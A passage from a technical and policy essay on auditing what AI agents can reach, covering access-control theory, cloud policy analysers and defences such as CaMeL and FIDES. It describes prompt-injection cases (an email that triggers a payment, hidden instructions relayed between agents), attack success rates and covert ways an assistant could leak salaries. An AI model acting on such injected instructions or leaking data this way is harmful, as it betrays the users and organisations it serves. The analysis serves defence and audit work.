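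The remaining duties would depend on purpose. Purpose would determine whether the access is justified, since a payroll agent, unlike a meeting assistant, needs salary records. It would also determine whether the system needs the safeguards that the AI Act requires for decisions about people, such as human oversight and checks for bias in its data. Those safeguards would apply with or without elevated reach. Duties based on capability would stay with the model's provider, which is best placed to protect the weights and block dangerous advice.

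Under this combination, the office assistant's customer would have to cut the path to the personnel database, because the assistant's purpose doesn't justify it. The CV ranker's duties would not change. The sealed model's operators would have no extra security duties until somebody proposed connecting the model to something, and would then have to reclassify it. The retailer could keep an agent that restarts servers and resets passwords, with the security duties that follow, but would have to remove the agent's ability to change its own permissions.

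The burden would fall mostly on ordinary businesses. A small firm whose agent pays suppliers would have new duties, and it may employ nobody who can trace an access path. Lawmakers could reduce this burden by letting vendors supply configurations they have already checked, which customers could use unchanged.

The European Commission probably could not introduce such a rule by itself. Nugteren suggests that it consider autonomy when using its power under Article 7 to add high-risk uses to Annex III. But Article 7 covers only systems intended for use in one of the eight existing areas, so the Commission could not use it to classify a retailer's IT agent as high-risk based on the agent's credentials. That would require amending the Act, and the simplest amendment might leave Annex III unchanged and add the security duties to the rules for deployers.

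## What access-control theory says can be proved

The draft reach rule would make deployers produce evidence that their limits work, and the strongest evidence would be a mathematical proof that the office assistant can never read the personnel database. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied when such proofs are possible. The answer depends mainly on how a system's permissions can change, but also on what must be proved, because showing that the assistant can never gain a permission is much easier than showing that the salaries can never leak to it.

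### The access matrix and the safety question

An access matrix is a table of who may do what. Each row is a subject, meaning something that can act, such as a user, a program or an AI agent. Each column is an object, meaning something that a subject can act on. Subjects can act on each other, so they have columns too. The office assistant's matrix looks like this, leaving out an empty column for the assistant itself:

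| | Mailbox | Recordings folder | Personnel database | Service account | Ticketing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | read, send | | | run code | request |
| Service account | | read, write | | | |
| Ticketing agent | | | read | | |

The matrix entries are the same as the arrows in the access graph. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) added a precise model of how such a matrix changes. In the model, a system has a fixed set of commands, each of which checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, performs a short list of operations. An operation can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or an object. For example, a file's owner can share it using a command that checks for "own" in the owner's cell and then enters "read" in a friend's cell.

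The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could add a given right to a cell that lacks it. For the office assistant, an auditor would ask whether "read" can ever appear in the empty cell under the personnel database.

The auditor first has to remove trusted people from the matrix, as Harrison and colleagues recommend for "reliable" subjects. An administrator can grant the assistant access at any time, so an analysis that includes administrators will always find that the assistant could gain access. Any proof of safety therefore holds only if the administrators don't grant the access themselves.

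### Why no method works for every system

Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every set of commands and every starting matrix. Their proof shows that a protection system can behave like a computer. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that moves along an endless tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time, following a fixed table of rules. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will ever reach its final state. The proof builds an access matrix that imitates such a machine:

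- Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
- The symbol on a square becomes a right that the subject holds over itself.
- The machine's current state becomes another right, which only the subject for the square being read holds over itself.
- Each rule of the machine becomes a command that checks for a particular state and symbol, deletes them and enters their replacements.
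- When the machine moves beyond the part of the tape it has used, the command also creates a new subject.

The machine's final state is also represented as a right, which appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that always answered the safety question could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine finishes, which is impossible. Even for some individual sets of commands, no algorithm can always answer the safety question, so writing a separate checker for each product would not always help.

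This theorem is about a right appearing anywhere new in the matrix, but an auditor usually cares about one cell. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found a flaw in the 1976 argument connecting the general question to a question about one named object. They then proved that whether a right can appear is undecidable even for one named subject and one named object.

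Miller and Shapiro cite at least three protection systems for which researchers have shown that the safety question is decidable. They complain that readers take the undecidability result to mean that nobody can ever answer the question, though they also say it is "depressingly easy" to design rules that make it undecidable.

Harrison and colleagues compare the situation to grammars for programming languages. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but a standard test certifies a large class of grammars as unambiguous, and most programming languages have a grammar in that class. A grammar that fails the test may still be unambiguous, but its designer has no guarantee.

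The class they found for protection systems, in which every command performs a single operation, is much less useful. Such a command cannot create a subject and give it a distinguishing right in the same step, so new subjects all look alike and one of them can stand in for the rest. This limits how long the shortest route to a leak can be, and an algorithm can try every route up to that length. Tripunitara and Li found an error here too. The original proof ignored deletions, although deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak under the paper's definition. Their corrected proof shows that the problem is still decidable. But the restriction rules out a command as ordinary as one that creates a file and makes the user its owner, because that takes two operations, and Harrison and colleagues admit that single-operation systems are not very realistic.

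Real computers have limited storage, so in principle an algorithm could check every matrix they can hold, but there are too many to check in practice. Ten accounts, a hundred resources and three rights give 3,000 possible entries, and therefore 2^3000 possible matrices. Harrison and colleagues prove that even if no command can create anything, the general problem is among the hardest solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and it probably takes exponential time.

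### The take-grant model

The take-grant model makes the safety question much easier to answer by fixing the commands in advance. It represents permissions as a graph and adds two rights, "take" and "grant". If one subject has "take" over another, it can copy any right the other holds. If it has "grant", it can give the other any right it holds itself. Subjects can also create new subjects and objects, and remove their own rights. These are the only ways permissions can change. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, showed how to answer the safety question under these rules in time proportional to the size of the graph.

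Suppose the customer gives the ticketing agent a take right over the assistant, so that the agent can open a user's mailbox when a support ticket requires it. The assistant gets no take or grant right over the agent. This looks like a one-way arrangement, but the assistant can still gain permission to read the personnel database in four steps:

1. The assistant creates a folder for credentials, with take and grant rights over it.
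2. The ticketing agent takes the grant right over the folder from the assistant.
3. The ticketing agent uses that grant right to put its permission to read the database in the folder.
4. The assistant takes the permission from the folder.

*The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (Bishop, 1988) gives the general rule that if two subjects cooperate, rights can travel in either direction along a take or grant arrow between them. The test can therefore ignore the direction of arrows between subjects. It groups subjects joined by such arrows into "islands", in which any subject can obtain any right that another holds. It then checks for certain paths, called bridges, that connect islands through passive objects such as folders.

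In the example, the assistant and the ticketing agent are on the same island, so the assistant can obtain the permission. If the customer removes the take right and no other chain of take and grant arrows connects the two, the test proves that the assistant can't obtain the permission. The proof holds however many folders and accounts the agents create, because a new object is connected only to its creator, and creation alone cannot join separate parts of the graph.

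The test takes roughly twice as long for a company with twice as many accounts and permissions, so it is practical even for large graphs. But real permission systems have more kinds of rules than take and grant, so somebody has to translate them into the model, and mistakes in the translation carry over into the proof.

The test also assumes that every subject will cooperate, although a well-behaved ticketing agent would refuse to carry out the third step. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, suggest counting how many subjects would have to take part, since many collaborators are harder to enlist than a few. A high count is less reassuring for AI agents, because a single malicious text might pass from agent to agent and get each one to cooperate.

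### Permission and authority

Removing the take right prevents a user from acquiring the permission, but the user may still learn the salaries. Bishop and Snyder distinguish *de jure* acquisition, in which a user gets information by using a right, from *de facto* acquisition, in which a user gets it whether or not they have the right. They model *de facto* acquisition with dashed arrows and a separate set of rules.

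Two of those rules show how information from the personnel database can reach the office assistant. The ticketing agent writes its answers to a message queue that the assistant reads, so the "post" rule adds a dashed arrow from the assistant to the agent, meaning that the assistant can read what the agent passes on. The agent can read the personnel database, so the "spy" rule extends the dashed arrow from the assistant to the database. Neither step changes the matrix. Bishop and Snyder show that testing for such paths also takes linear time, even when the paths combine transfers of rights and information.

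Miller and Shapiro adapted their distinction between permission and authority from this work, with authority including indirect access. They add that permission depends on the level at which somebody looks at the system, while authority does not. For example, the cloud provider's console would show no permission connecting the assistant to the database, but a dashboard for managing agents might list "ask about staff" as one of the assistant's permissions. A deployer could truthfully report either to an auditor, so a legal rule should refer to authority or specify the level at which permissions are assessed.

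Miller first defined permission and authority informally. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions based on a small programming language. These definitions distinguish what a program can do now from what it could eventually do, and they cover both kinds of bound described earlier, those that take programs' behaviour into account and those that don't. Nobody can yet prove the tighter, behavioural kind for a large language model, so an auditor has to rely on the permissions around it.

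### The confused deputy

The ticketing agent's tendency to help is an old problem in computer security. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operating system let the company's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, write files in its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it and destroyed the billing information.

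The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission to write in the directory, and it had no way to specify which it was using. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Checking file names did not work well either, because the compiler's code would have had to account for every sensitive file that anyone might add later.

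Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over. The `cat` command described earlier works similarly.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy problem for AI agents. Given a set **R** of permitted (party, resource) pairs, an agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and (agent, resource) is in **R** but (user, resource) is not. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access to the personnel database for administrative work, but the employee does not.

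This definition compares the agent with the authenticated user who started the task. It would not cover an outsider's email that misleads an assistant working for a personnel manager, because the authenticated user is the manager, who is allowed to see salaries even though the outsider is not. An auditor therefore has to check the rights of everyone whose text can influence the agent.

A language model that passes on requests fits both Hardy's account and Miller's. In Miller's terms, the assistant has no permission to use the database but has authority over it through the ticketing agent. In Hardy's terms, the ticketing agent is the deputy, because it uses its own database access on the assistant's behalf. The assistant can be a deputy too, because it acts with the employee's permissions while reading email from strangers.

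*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack of this kind. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance agent but omits the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment. It can check the caller's identity, but it cannot detect that a sentence in an email prompted the call.

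The paper also lists ways agents differ from a program like Hardy's compiler. An agent's decision to act is probabilistic and depends on the input's wording; people and several programs share the chain of authority; and the malicious request arrives inside ordinary content. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a language model "inherently confusable" because it does not distinguish between instructions and data.

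Capabilities would still help. The assistant could send the ticketing agent a capability for one support ticket, to use instead of its standing access to the database. An email from an outsider would then achieve much less. But if a personnel manager gives the assistant a capability for salary records, a later email might persuade the model to use it. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) formally defines when a program is free of confused deputy attacks. It relates that definition to the integrity of information flows, which roughly means that untrusted input cannot affect things it should not. An agent that decides what to do next by reading its email has little of that integrity.

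### Confinement

Suppose an auditor accepts that the assistant needs salary records for some task, and asks only that it not pass them on. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run an untrusted program on confidential data without letting the program leak the data to its owner. Lampson assumed that the system already blocked all unauthorised access, and still found three kinds of route:

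- **Storage:** the program writes the data somewhere its owner can read later, such as a file or its own memory.
- **Legitimate channels:** the program hides the data in something it is supposed to send, such as the bill for its services.
- **Covert channels:** the program signals through something that nobody meant for communication. For example, it can vary how heavily it uses the machine while another program watches the machine slow down.

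The office assistant has all of these. It can save a salary in the recordings folder, put it in an email, or delay its replies in a pattern. A salary from 0 to 255,000, rounded to the nearest thousand, takes one of 256 values, so leaking it requires only eight bits. The assistant could send those bits in an email that never mentions money by choosing between two phrasings in eight places.

Lampson proposed rules that would close these routes. A confined program must keep no memory between calls, and any untrusted program it calls must be confined too. The caller must also determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. This last rule could work for a bill that the customer can calculate in advance, but it can't work for an assistant that writes emails, because the user would have to determine every word the assistant was supposed to write.

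According to course slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply to Lampson that a system could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would slow it down unreasonably. His conclusion about legitimate channels fits programs with fixed outputs better than it fits agents that write prose.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves a similar limit for AI agents. It proposes permissions that can only narrow as one agent passes them to another, and proves that they stop several attacks, including sending data to an unauthorised outside destination. But it also proves that a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of messages cannot prevent leaks through a channel that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. The reason, as described earlier, is that harmful and innocent emails use the same permission. *DelegateGuard*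 concludes that systems also need to monitor content and have rules for deliberately releasing protected information.

### Noninterference

Noninterference is a more precise way to state that information does not get through. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, define it for groups of users. One group does not interfere with another if the first group's actions do not affect what the second group sees.

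Formally, let *w* be any sequence of commands that users give the system, and let *w*′ be the same sequence without group *G*'s commands. *G* does not interfere with user *u* if *u* sees the same output after *w* as after *w*′, for every possible *w*. In the example, *G* is the personnel staff and *u* is the assistant. A proof of noninterference would mean that the staff could enter, change or delete any salary without altering anything the assistant sees. The proof would cover copies in the ticketing agent's memory as well as direct access.

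SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, says the idea gave a formal basis to military systems that keep several levels of classified information apart. The idea is often too strict for an office. If the ticketing agent looks up an employee's manager in the personnel database to forward a support ticket, and tells the assistant where the ticket went, the staff's entries have affected what the assistant sees. The customer would have to allow that as an exception. Exceptions make it possible to infer information that is otherwise hidden, and Goguen and Meseguer expressly leave inference out of their approach. For example, an assistant that is allowed to see a department's total payroll each month can work out a new employee's salary by subtraction if nothing else has changed.

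A proof also covers only the outputs included in the model of the system. If the model omits timing, a delayed reply can still carry information. Goguen and Meseguer describe four stages of work: finding out what security an organisation needs, stating it formally, modelling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. They consider only the last purely mathematical. An auditor with a valid proof still has to check whether the model matches the software and whether the requirement was right. Some recent agent designs track where each piece of data came from, which makes a limited form of this reasoning possible for the software around the language model.

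### Proofs that a regulator can demand

If a law required proof of what each deployment cannot reach, some deployers would be unable to provide it. The law could instead accept proofs for deployments whose permissions change only in restricted ways, and treat every other deployment as able to reach whatever its deployer cannot rule out. Language designers treat grammars that fail the ambiguity test the same way. Some safe deployments would count as unsafe, but their deployers could redesign them.

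The simplest restriction is that no agent, and no account that an agent can use, may create accounts or change permissions. Administrators would make all such changes, and between changes, finding what an agent can reach would be an ordinary search for paths through a fixed graph.

A deployment might need more freedom, for example because its agent shares folders with colleagues. If the accounts and resources stay fixed and commands test only for the presence of rights, an auditor can get a reliable answer by ignoring deletions. The auditor adds every right that some command could add, and repeats this until nothing changes. If the matrix has 3,000 possible entries, there can be at most 3,000 additions. Nobody can gain a right that never appears, but a right that does appear may also be impossible to gain, since the method may combine rights that no one could hold at the same time. Tripunitara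 and Li report that researchers have used approximations of this kind to make the safety question decidable in several settings. The method does not work directly for systems with "deny" rules, where deleting an entry can open up access.

The retailer could not honestly offer a proof for its IT agent until it removed the agent's power to create accounts and grant permissions.

The law would also have to specify what the deployer must prove. A deployer can reasonably prove that no chain of permissions and messages leads from the assistant to the personnel database. But if the assistant needs the database and can also email strangers, the deployer cannot prove from permissions alone that salary data will stay inside the company.

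Harrison and colleagues point out that, in systems with single-operation commands, a short list of commands is enough to prove a configuration unsafe, although finding the list may be hard, but that there is probably no method that guarantees a short proof for every safe configuration. An inspector could therefore refute a deployer's claim of safety with one such list of commands. It therefore makes sense for the law to require the deployer to prove safety, because the deployer can choose a design simple enough to prove safe.

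## Computing what a system can reach from its configuration

Once only administrators can change permissions, most of the work of finding what the office assistant can reach is building the graph. The information comes from access policies, firewall and routing rules, the agent's tool list, and the credentials that users and other programs let it use. An auditor has to export all of this as of one date, translate it into a common form, and check whether any path leads to the personnel database. Cloud companies have automated much of this work for policies and networks, but hardly any of it for agents.

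### Access policies as formulas

People misread access policies because their statements interact. In AWS, Amazon's cloud service, each statement allows or denies certain actions on certain resources, sometimes only under conditions such as the request coming from a particular network address. AWS allows a request only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it.

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, an Amazon tool that translates a policy into a logical formula about who is asking, for which action, on which resource. If *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are the conditions in the allow statements, and *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on are those in the deny statements, the policy grants a request exactly when this is true:

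(*A*₁ ∨ *A*₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(*D*₁ ∨ *D*₂ ∨ …)

Zelkova passes the formula to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. The solver can therefore check a claim about every possible request without trying each one.

In the paper's example, a university course keeps its exam and answer sheet in one folder. The policy lets everyone read the folder, except that students can't read the answers. The teacher wanted students to read the exam and teaching assistants to read both files. Comparing the policy with that intent shows that it also lets any stranger read the answers and the class list. An auditor can make the same comparison by writing the limit as a second policy ("only personnel staff and the ticketing agent may read this database") and checking whether the real policy ever allows more. The result is either a proof that it doesn't or an example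 of a request that breaks the limit.

Wildcards in names make the problem very hard in the worst case, but Zelkova answered 99 per cent of questions about real policies in under 160 milliseconds.

A single policy rarely determines who can read a database, because AWS combines policies attached to the resource, to the caller and to the whole organisation. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, show why an auditor can't analyse each policy separately and then combine the answers. In their example, a role called Ace in account 111 tries to read a photo store in account 222. The store's policy grants access to account 111 but doesn't mention Ace, so on its own it appears to give Ace no access. But account 111 can pass on the access it received, so whether Ace can read the store depends on whether anyone in account 111 has given Ace permission.

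Amazon's newer tool models this kind of delegation by checking the store's policy twice, once for Ace and once for account 111. On a million requests, its median time was 182 milliseconds, and it solved 99 per cent within 349 milliseconds. Barnett and colleagues also compared the model with AWS's real authorisation code on about 1,500 combinations of policies and found no disagreement. AWS's public documentation missed two unusual cases, which the company has since corrected, and an auditor who had built a model from it before then would have copied both errors.

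AWS customers can run a similar analysis themselves. AWS (2025) added a feature to its IAM Access Analyzer that lists every user and role in an organisation with access to chosen storage or databases, and checks again daily. For the personnel database, the list would include the ticketing agent's role but not the office assistant, which reaches the database indirectly.

Other companies have built their own analysers. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes how the software company Stedi encoded AWS's policy language in an existing solver to prove that staff accounts can never access customer data.

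The conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* presents a simplified Zelkova and concludes that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for this problem. That may well be true for a security team that wants to catch common mistakes. But a deployer who tells a regulator that an assistant cannot reach a database is making a claim about every possible request, and a handful of checks can't support that. AWS, which has tools to promote here, similarly says of its Cedar policy language that trying sample cases catches only the obvious problems.

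### Network rules and attack paths

A program with permission to read a database still needs a connection to it. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes, Bayless and colleagues) describes Tiros, which uses more than 240 rules about how AWS's networking components behave and a snapshot of one customer's network to determine, for example, whether anyone on the internet can open a remote login session on any of the customer's machines. Tiros sends no traffic, so it can examine networks that are too large to probe. *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths* describes Tiros's analysis as complete for the features it supports, meaning that it will find a path if one exists.

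On 10,000 real network snapshots from December 2018, Tiros took a median of 1.39 seconds with one solver and 5.1 seconds with another. The first solver could usually also handle artificial networks of 100,000 machines. But it took almost an hour on one network of 10,000 machines that the second solved in 81 seconds, because that network had a vast number of separate paths and the first solver had to find them one at a time. It would be easier for an auditor to check only whether an open path exists than to find every one, as the test required.

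AWS already uses Tiros to generate part of its audit evidence for PCI DSS, the payment card industry standard that the draft reach rule borrows from.

Header space analysis works on networks from any manufacturer. Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown's *Header Space Analysis* (2012) treats a packet's header as a string of *L* bits, regardless of what its fields mean, so each header is one point in a space of 2^*L* points. Each router is then a function that moves points, and an auditor can follow a whole region of the space through the network to see which packets would arrive. Their software checked reachability between two parts of Stanford University's backbone network in 13 seconds.

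An attack-path graph shows accounts and machines together with the steps an intruder could take from each, such as resetting a password, reading a stored credential or exploiting a known software flaw. BloodHound, a tool that both attackers and defenders use, draws such graphs for Microsoft's directory of user accounts. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* explains that finding ways to gain extra privileges often requires analysing relationships between services, and that tools which only match patterns in policy text produce both false alarms and misses. Attack-path analysis is the closest established practice to computing an agent's reach, since the route through the ticketing agent also crosses from one service to another.

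### The office assistant as a query

The office assistant's graph is small enough to work through by hand. Below, `may(x, o, r)` means that *x* has permission to perform operation *o* on *r*, `reach(x, o, r)` means that *x* can get *o* performed on *r* by some route, and the arrow means "if".

```
may(assistant, read, mailbox)
may(assistant, send, mailbox)
may(assistant, run_code, service_account)
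may(assistant, request, ticketing_agent)
may(service_account, read, recordings)
may(service_account, write, recordings)
may(ticketing_agent, read, personnel_db)

Rule 1: reach(x, o, r) ← may(x, o, r)
Rule 2: reach(x, o, r) ← may(x, run_code, y) and reach(y, o, r)
Rule 3: reach(x, o, r) ← may(x, request, y) and reach(y, o, r)
```

Tiros has a similar recursive rule, under which one machine can tunnel to another directly or through a chain of machines. Rule 3 assumes that the answer comes back to whoever asked, so for a one-way connection the auditor would apply Rule 3 only to operations that change something.

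The query is `reach(assistant, read, personnel_db)`, and the solver answers it by applying the rules until they produce nothing new:

1. Rule 1 turns the seven permissions into seven `reach` facts, four of them about the assistant.
2. Rule 2 gives the assistant the service account's two operations on the recordings. Rule 3 gives it the ticketing agent's ability to read the personnel database.
3. Another pass adds nothing, so the solver stops.

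The assistant now has seven `reach` facts, which are the seven pairs in *R*(*a*). The query returns yes because the assistant may make requests to the ticketing agent and the ticketing agent may read the database. The solver can show that these two permissions are responsible.

If the customer deletes `may(assistant, request, ticketing_agent)` and runs the query again, rule 1 now produces six facts, rule 2 still adds the two about recordings, and rule 3 adds none. The assistant is left with five `reach` facts, none of them about the personnel database, so the answer is no. Deleting the ticketing agent's own permission would have the same effect on the query, but it would also stop the agent from using the database for its own work.

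That "no" depends on the list of facts being complete. Suppose the service account can also read a store of passwords and access tokens, and one of the tokens belongs to the ticketing agent. The auditor needs two more facts and a rule for stolen credentials:

```
may(service_account, read, secrets)
unlocks(secrets, ticketing_agent)

Rule 4: reach(x, o, r) ← reach(x, read, k) and unlocks(k, y) and reach(y, o, r)
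```

The answer changes back to yes because the assistant can run code as the service account, read the token and use it to act as the ticketing agent, even though nobody has restored the connection between the two agents.

In *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, Dey and Viradecha (2026) audited Agentverse, a platform for hosting AI agents, and found that it manages secrets per customer account rather than per agent. Unless a customer can show otherwise, an auditor should record every agent in such an account as able to reach every secret in it.

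### Entering an agent's tools in the graph

Cloud analysers already model roles and firewalls. They don't model what an agent's tools can do, so the auditor has to enter those capabilities by hand, roughly as follows.

| Component | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Tool with a plain-language description | Every operation that its code and credentials allow |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) server | A separate account with its own credentials and, if an outside company runs it, a place where data leaves the organisation |
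| OAuth scope | Every operation in the scope, on everything the consenting user can open |
| Code runner | All permissions of its account, all files and credentials on its machine, and every network address it can contact |
| Persistent memory | A resource that the agent reads and writes, with arrows to and from everyone else who can use it |
| Another agent | A request arrow, which brings in that agent's whole reach |

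Developers write a tool's description to guide when the model uses the tool, so the description is not reliable evidence of what the tool's credential allows. A tool described as "looks up the status of a ticket" may have a credential that gives access to the entire ticketing system. The auditor should therefore examine the code and the credential, and use the description only as a hint about where to look.

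MCP servers, which connect models to outside software, pose a further problem because their operators can add tools after an audit. Dey and Viradecha put downloads of MCP software at more than 110 million a month, so many deployments presumably depend on servers the deployer didn't write. A deployer can fix the list of tools during the audit and block new ones until someone has reviewed them. Otherwise the auditor should assume the server will offer any tool its credentials permit.

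OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask a user to give an app access to an account, and a scope defines the access the user agrees to. Scopes are often much broader than the task requires. An assistant that needs one calendar may receive permission for all of a user's calendars, including those that colleagues have shared. Its reach then grows whenever a colleague shares another calendar.

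Memory needs arrows for both reading and writing. If the assistant saves notes that the ticketing agent later reads, an outsider's text can travel from one to the other without a direct request between them. Calls to other agents may not have a fixed list of destinations. Agentverse's public registry held over 36,000 agents in early 2026, and an assistant free to contact any of them needs an arrow to an "unknown agent" that can keep or pass on whatever it receives.

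The graph must also include the people whose text the model reads. Anyone who can email the assistant may be able to make it act, so the auditor adds `may(outsider, request, assistant)`. With the original seven permissions, rule 3 then implies that an outsider can read the personnel database, because the assistant can email the answer back.

That fact should stay even if the system prompt tells the assistant to ignore instructions in emails, because whether the assistant obeys the prompt depends on the model and the attack. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran the same set of hidden instructions against systems built on five models, with no protection outside the model. The attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent with Claude Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the zero as immunity, since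 attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition got past every frontier model tested. A customer could also switch models without changing any permissions. A model's resistance belongs in an estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed, but it isn't a reason to remove an arrow.

### Agents that track where data came from

Software outside the model can justify removing or at least narrowing the outsider's arrow. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, uses two language models with an ordinary program, the interpreter, between them. The planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program that lists the tool calls to make. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads emails and documents and returns values such as a summary. The interpreter runs the Python program and never shows those values to the planning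 model.

Suppose the user wants to send a manager a summary of the day's email. The program fetches the messages, gets a summary from the quarantined model and sends it to the manager. If one of the messages contains an instruction to look up a salary, only the quarantined model reads it, and the program has no step that contacts the ticketing agent.

An attacker could still corrupt a value, for instance by getting the quarantined model to return the wrong address for a recipient. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL's interpreter therefore tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that uses those tags to allow or deny the call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an ordinary sandbox bases its decisions only on system-level permissions.

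Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and attacks hidden in what the tools return. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks and completes a comparable number of tasks. Other measurements of this family of designs show a considerably larger drop in completed tasks.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that follows similar principles but lets the agent plan as it goes. FIDES attaches two labels to all data, one for who may read it and one for whether it came from a trusted source. Combined data gets the stricter label of each kind. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. If either document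 is untrusted, the summary is untrusted too.

FIDES then checks each tool call against rules the deployer chooses. One rule might block any important action that untrusted text could have influenced, and another might block a message unless all its recipients are allowed to read the contents. Under the first rule, a plain agent becomes nearly useless after opening one email from a stranger. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in variables that the planning model can pass along without reading. It can also have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about the text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. The yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, so an attacker can hardly use it to pass instructions to the planning model.

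No attack in the benchmark succeeded with the checks on, after Costa and colleagues manually excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged. A plain agent without checks let 152 attacks through. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o without an attack.

| Setting | Plain agent, no checks | Plain agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
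| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

A customer deciding whether to adopt FIDES would compare it with an unprotected agent, which completes about 84 per cent of tasks on average over the four settings, against about 50 per cent for FIDES. The 8 per cent gain that Costa and colleagues highlight in their summary is over a basic agent under the same checks. Some of the lost tasks are ones the checks ought to block, such as a banking task that tells the agent to open a file and follow the instructions inside. Others failed because GPT-4o mixed up variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41.

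Both designs protect one agent at a time, but the office assistant works with another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues show how the protection can fail when one agent passes data to another. They built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both followed their plans correctly, but the agent in charge pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the hidden instruction in it and sent the email.

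In the office assistant's graph, CaMeL removes the arrow from the outsider to the assistant, but the assistant can create a new arrow from the outsider to the ticketing agent by quoting an email in a request. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted data source can fail this way, even if every agent is secure by itself.

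The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction and a set of attached values. The receiving agent's planning model has access only to the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded with CaMeL on each agent used a quoted request.

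Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL and multi-CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data, so it could not add a step that turned out to be needed. Better models seem to anticipate more of these cases, so the reductions will probably keep shrinking.

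An auditor can count such an interpreter as a barrier because it is fixed code that instructions in an email cannot override. How much it blocks depends on its policies, and the multi-CaMeL experiments ran with none, so they show that outsiders could not add new tool calls but don't show that salary data stayed with the right readers. Outsiders can still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. The interpreter is also known to sometimes label a value as trusted even though untrusted data helped determine it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that Python is a poor language for proving such properties in advance. *CaMeLoT* uses temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, to make some checks possible before a program runs.

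Attacks that resemble the legitimate task are harder to stop. *Bounded Agents* (2026) used 609 pairs of tasks and attacks to test a layer that limits what agents can delegate to each other. In 14 of the failures that remained (78 per cent), the attack used the same type of action as the task. If a user asks an agent to change a scheduled payment, a rule that permits such changes will also permit the attacker's change.

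### Gaps in the model of the system

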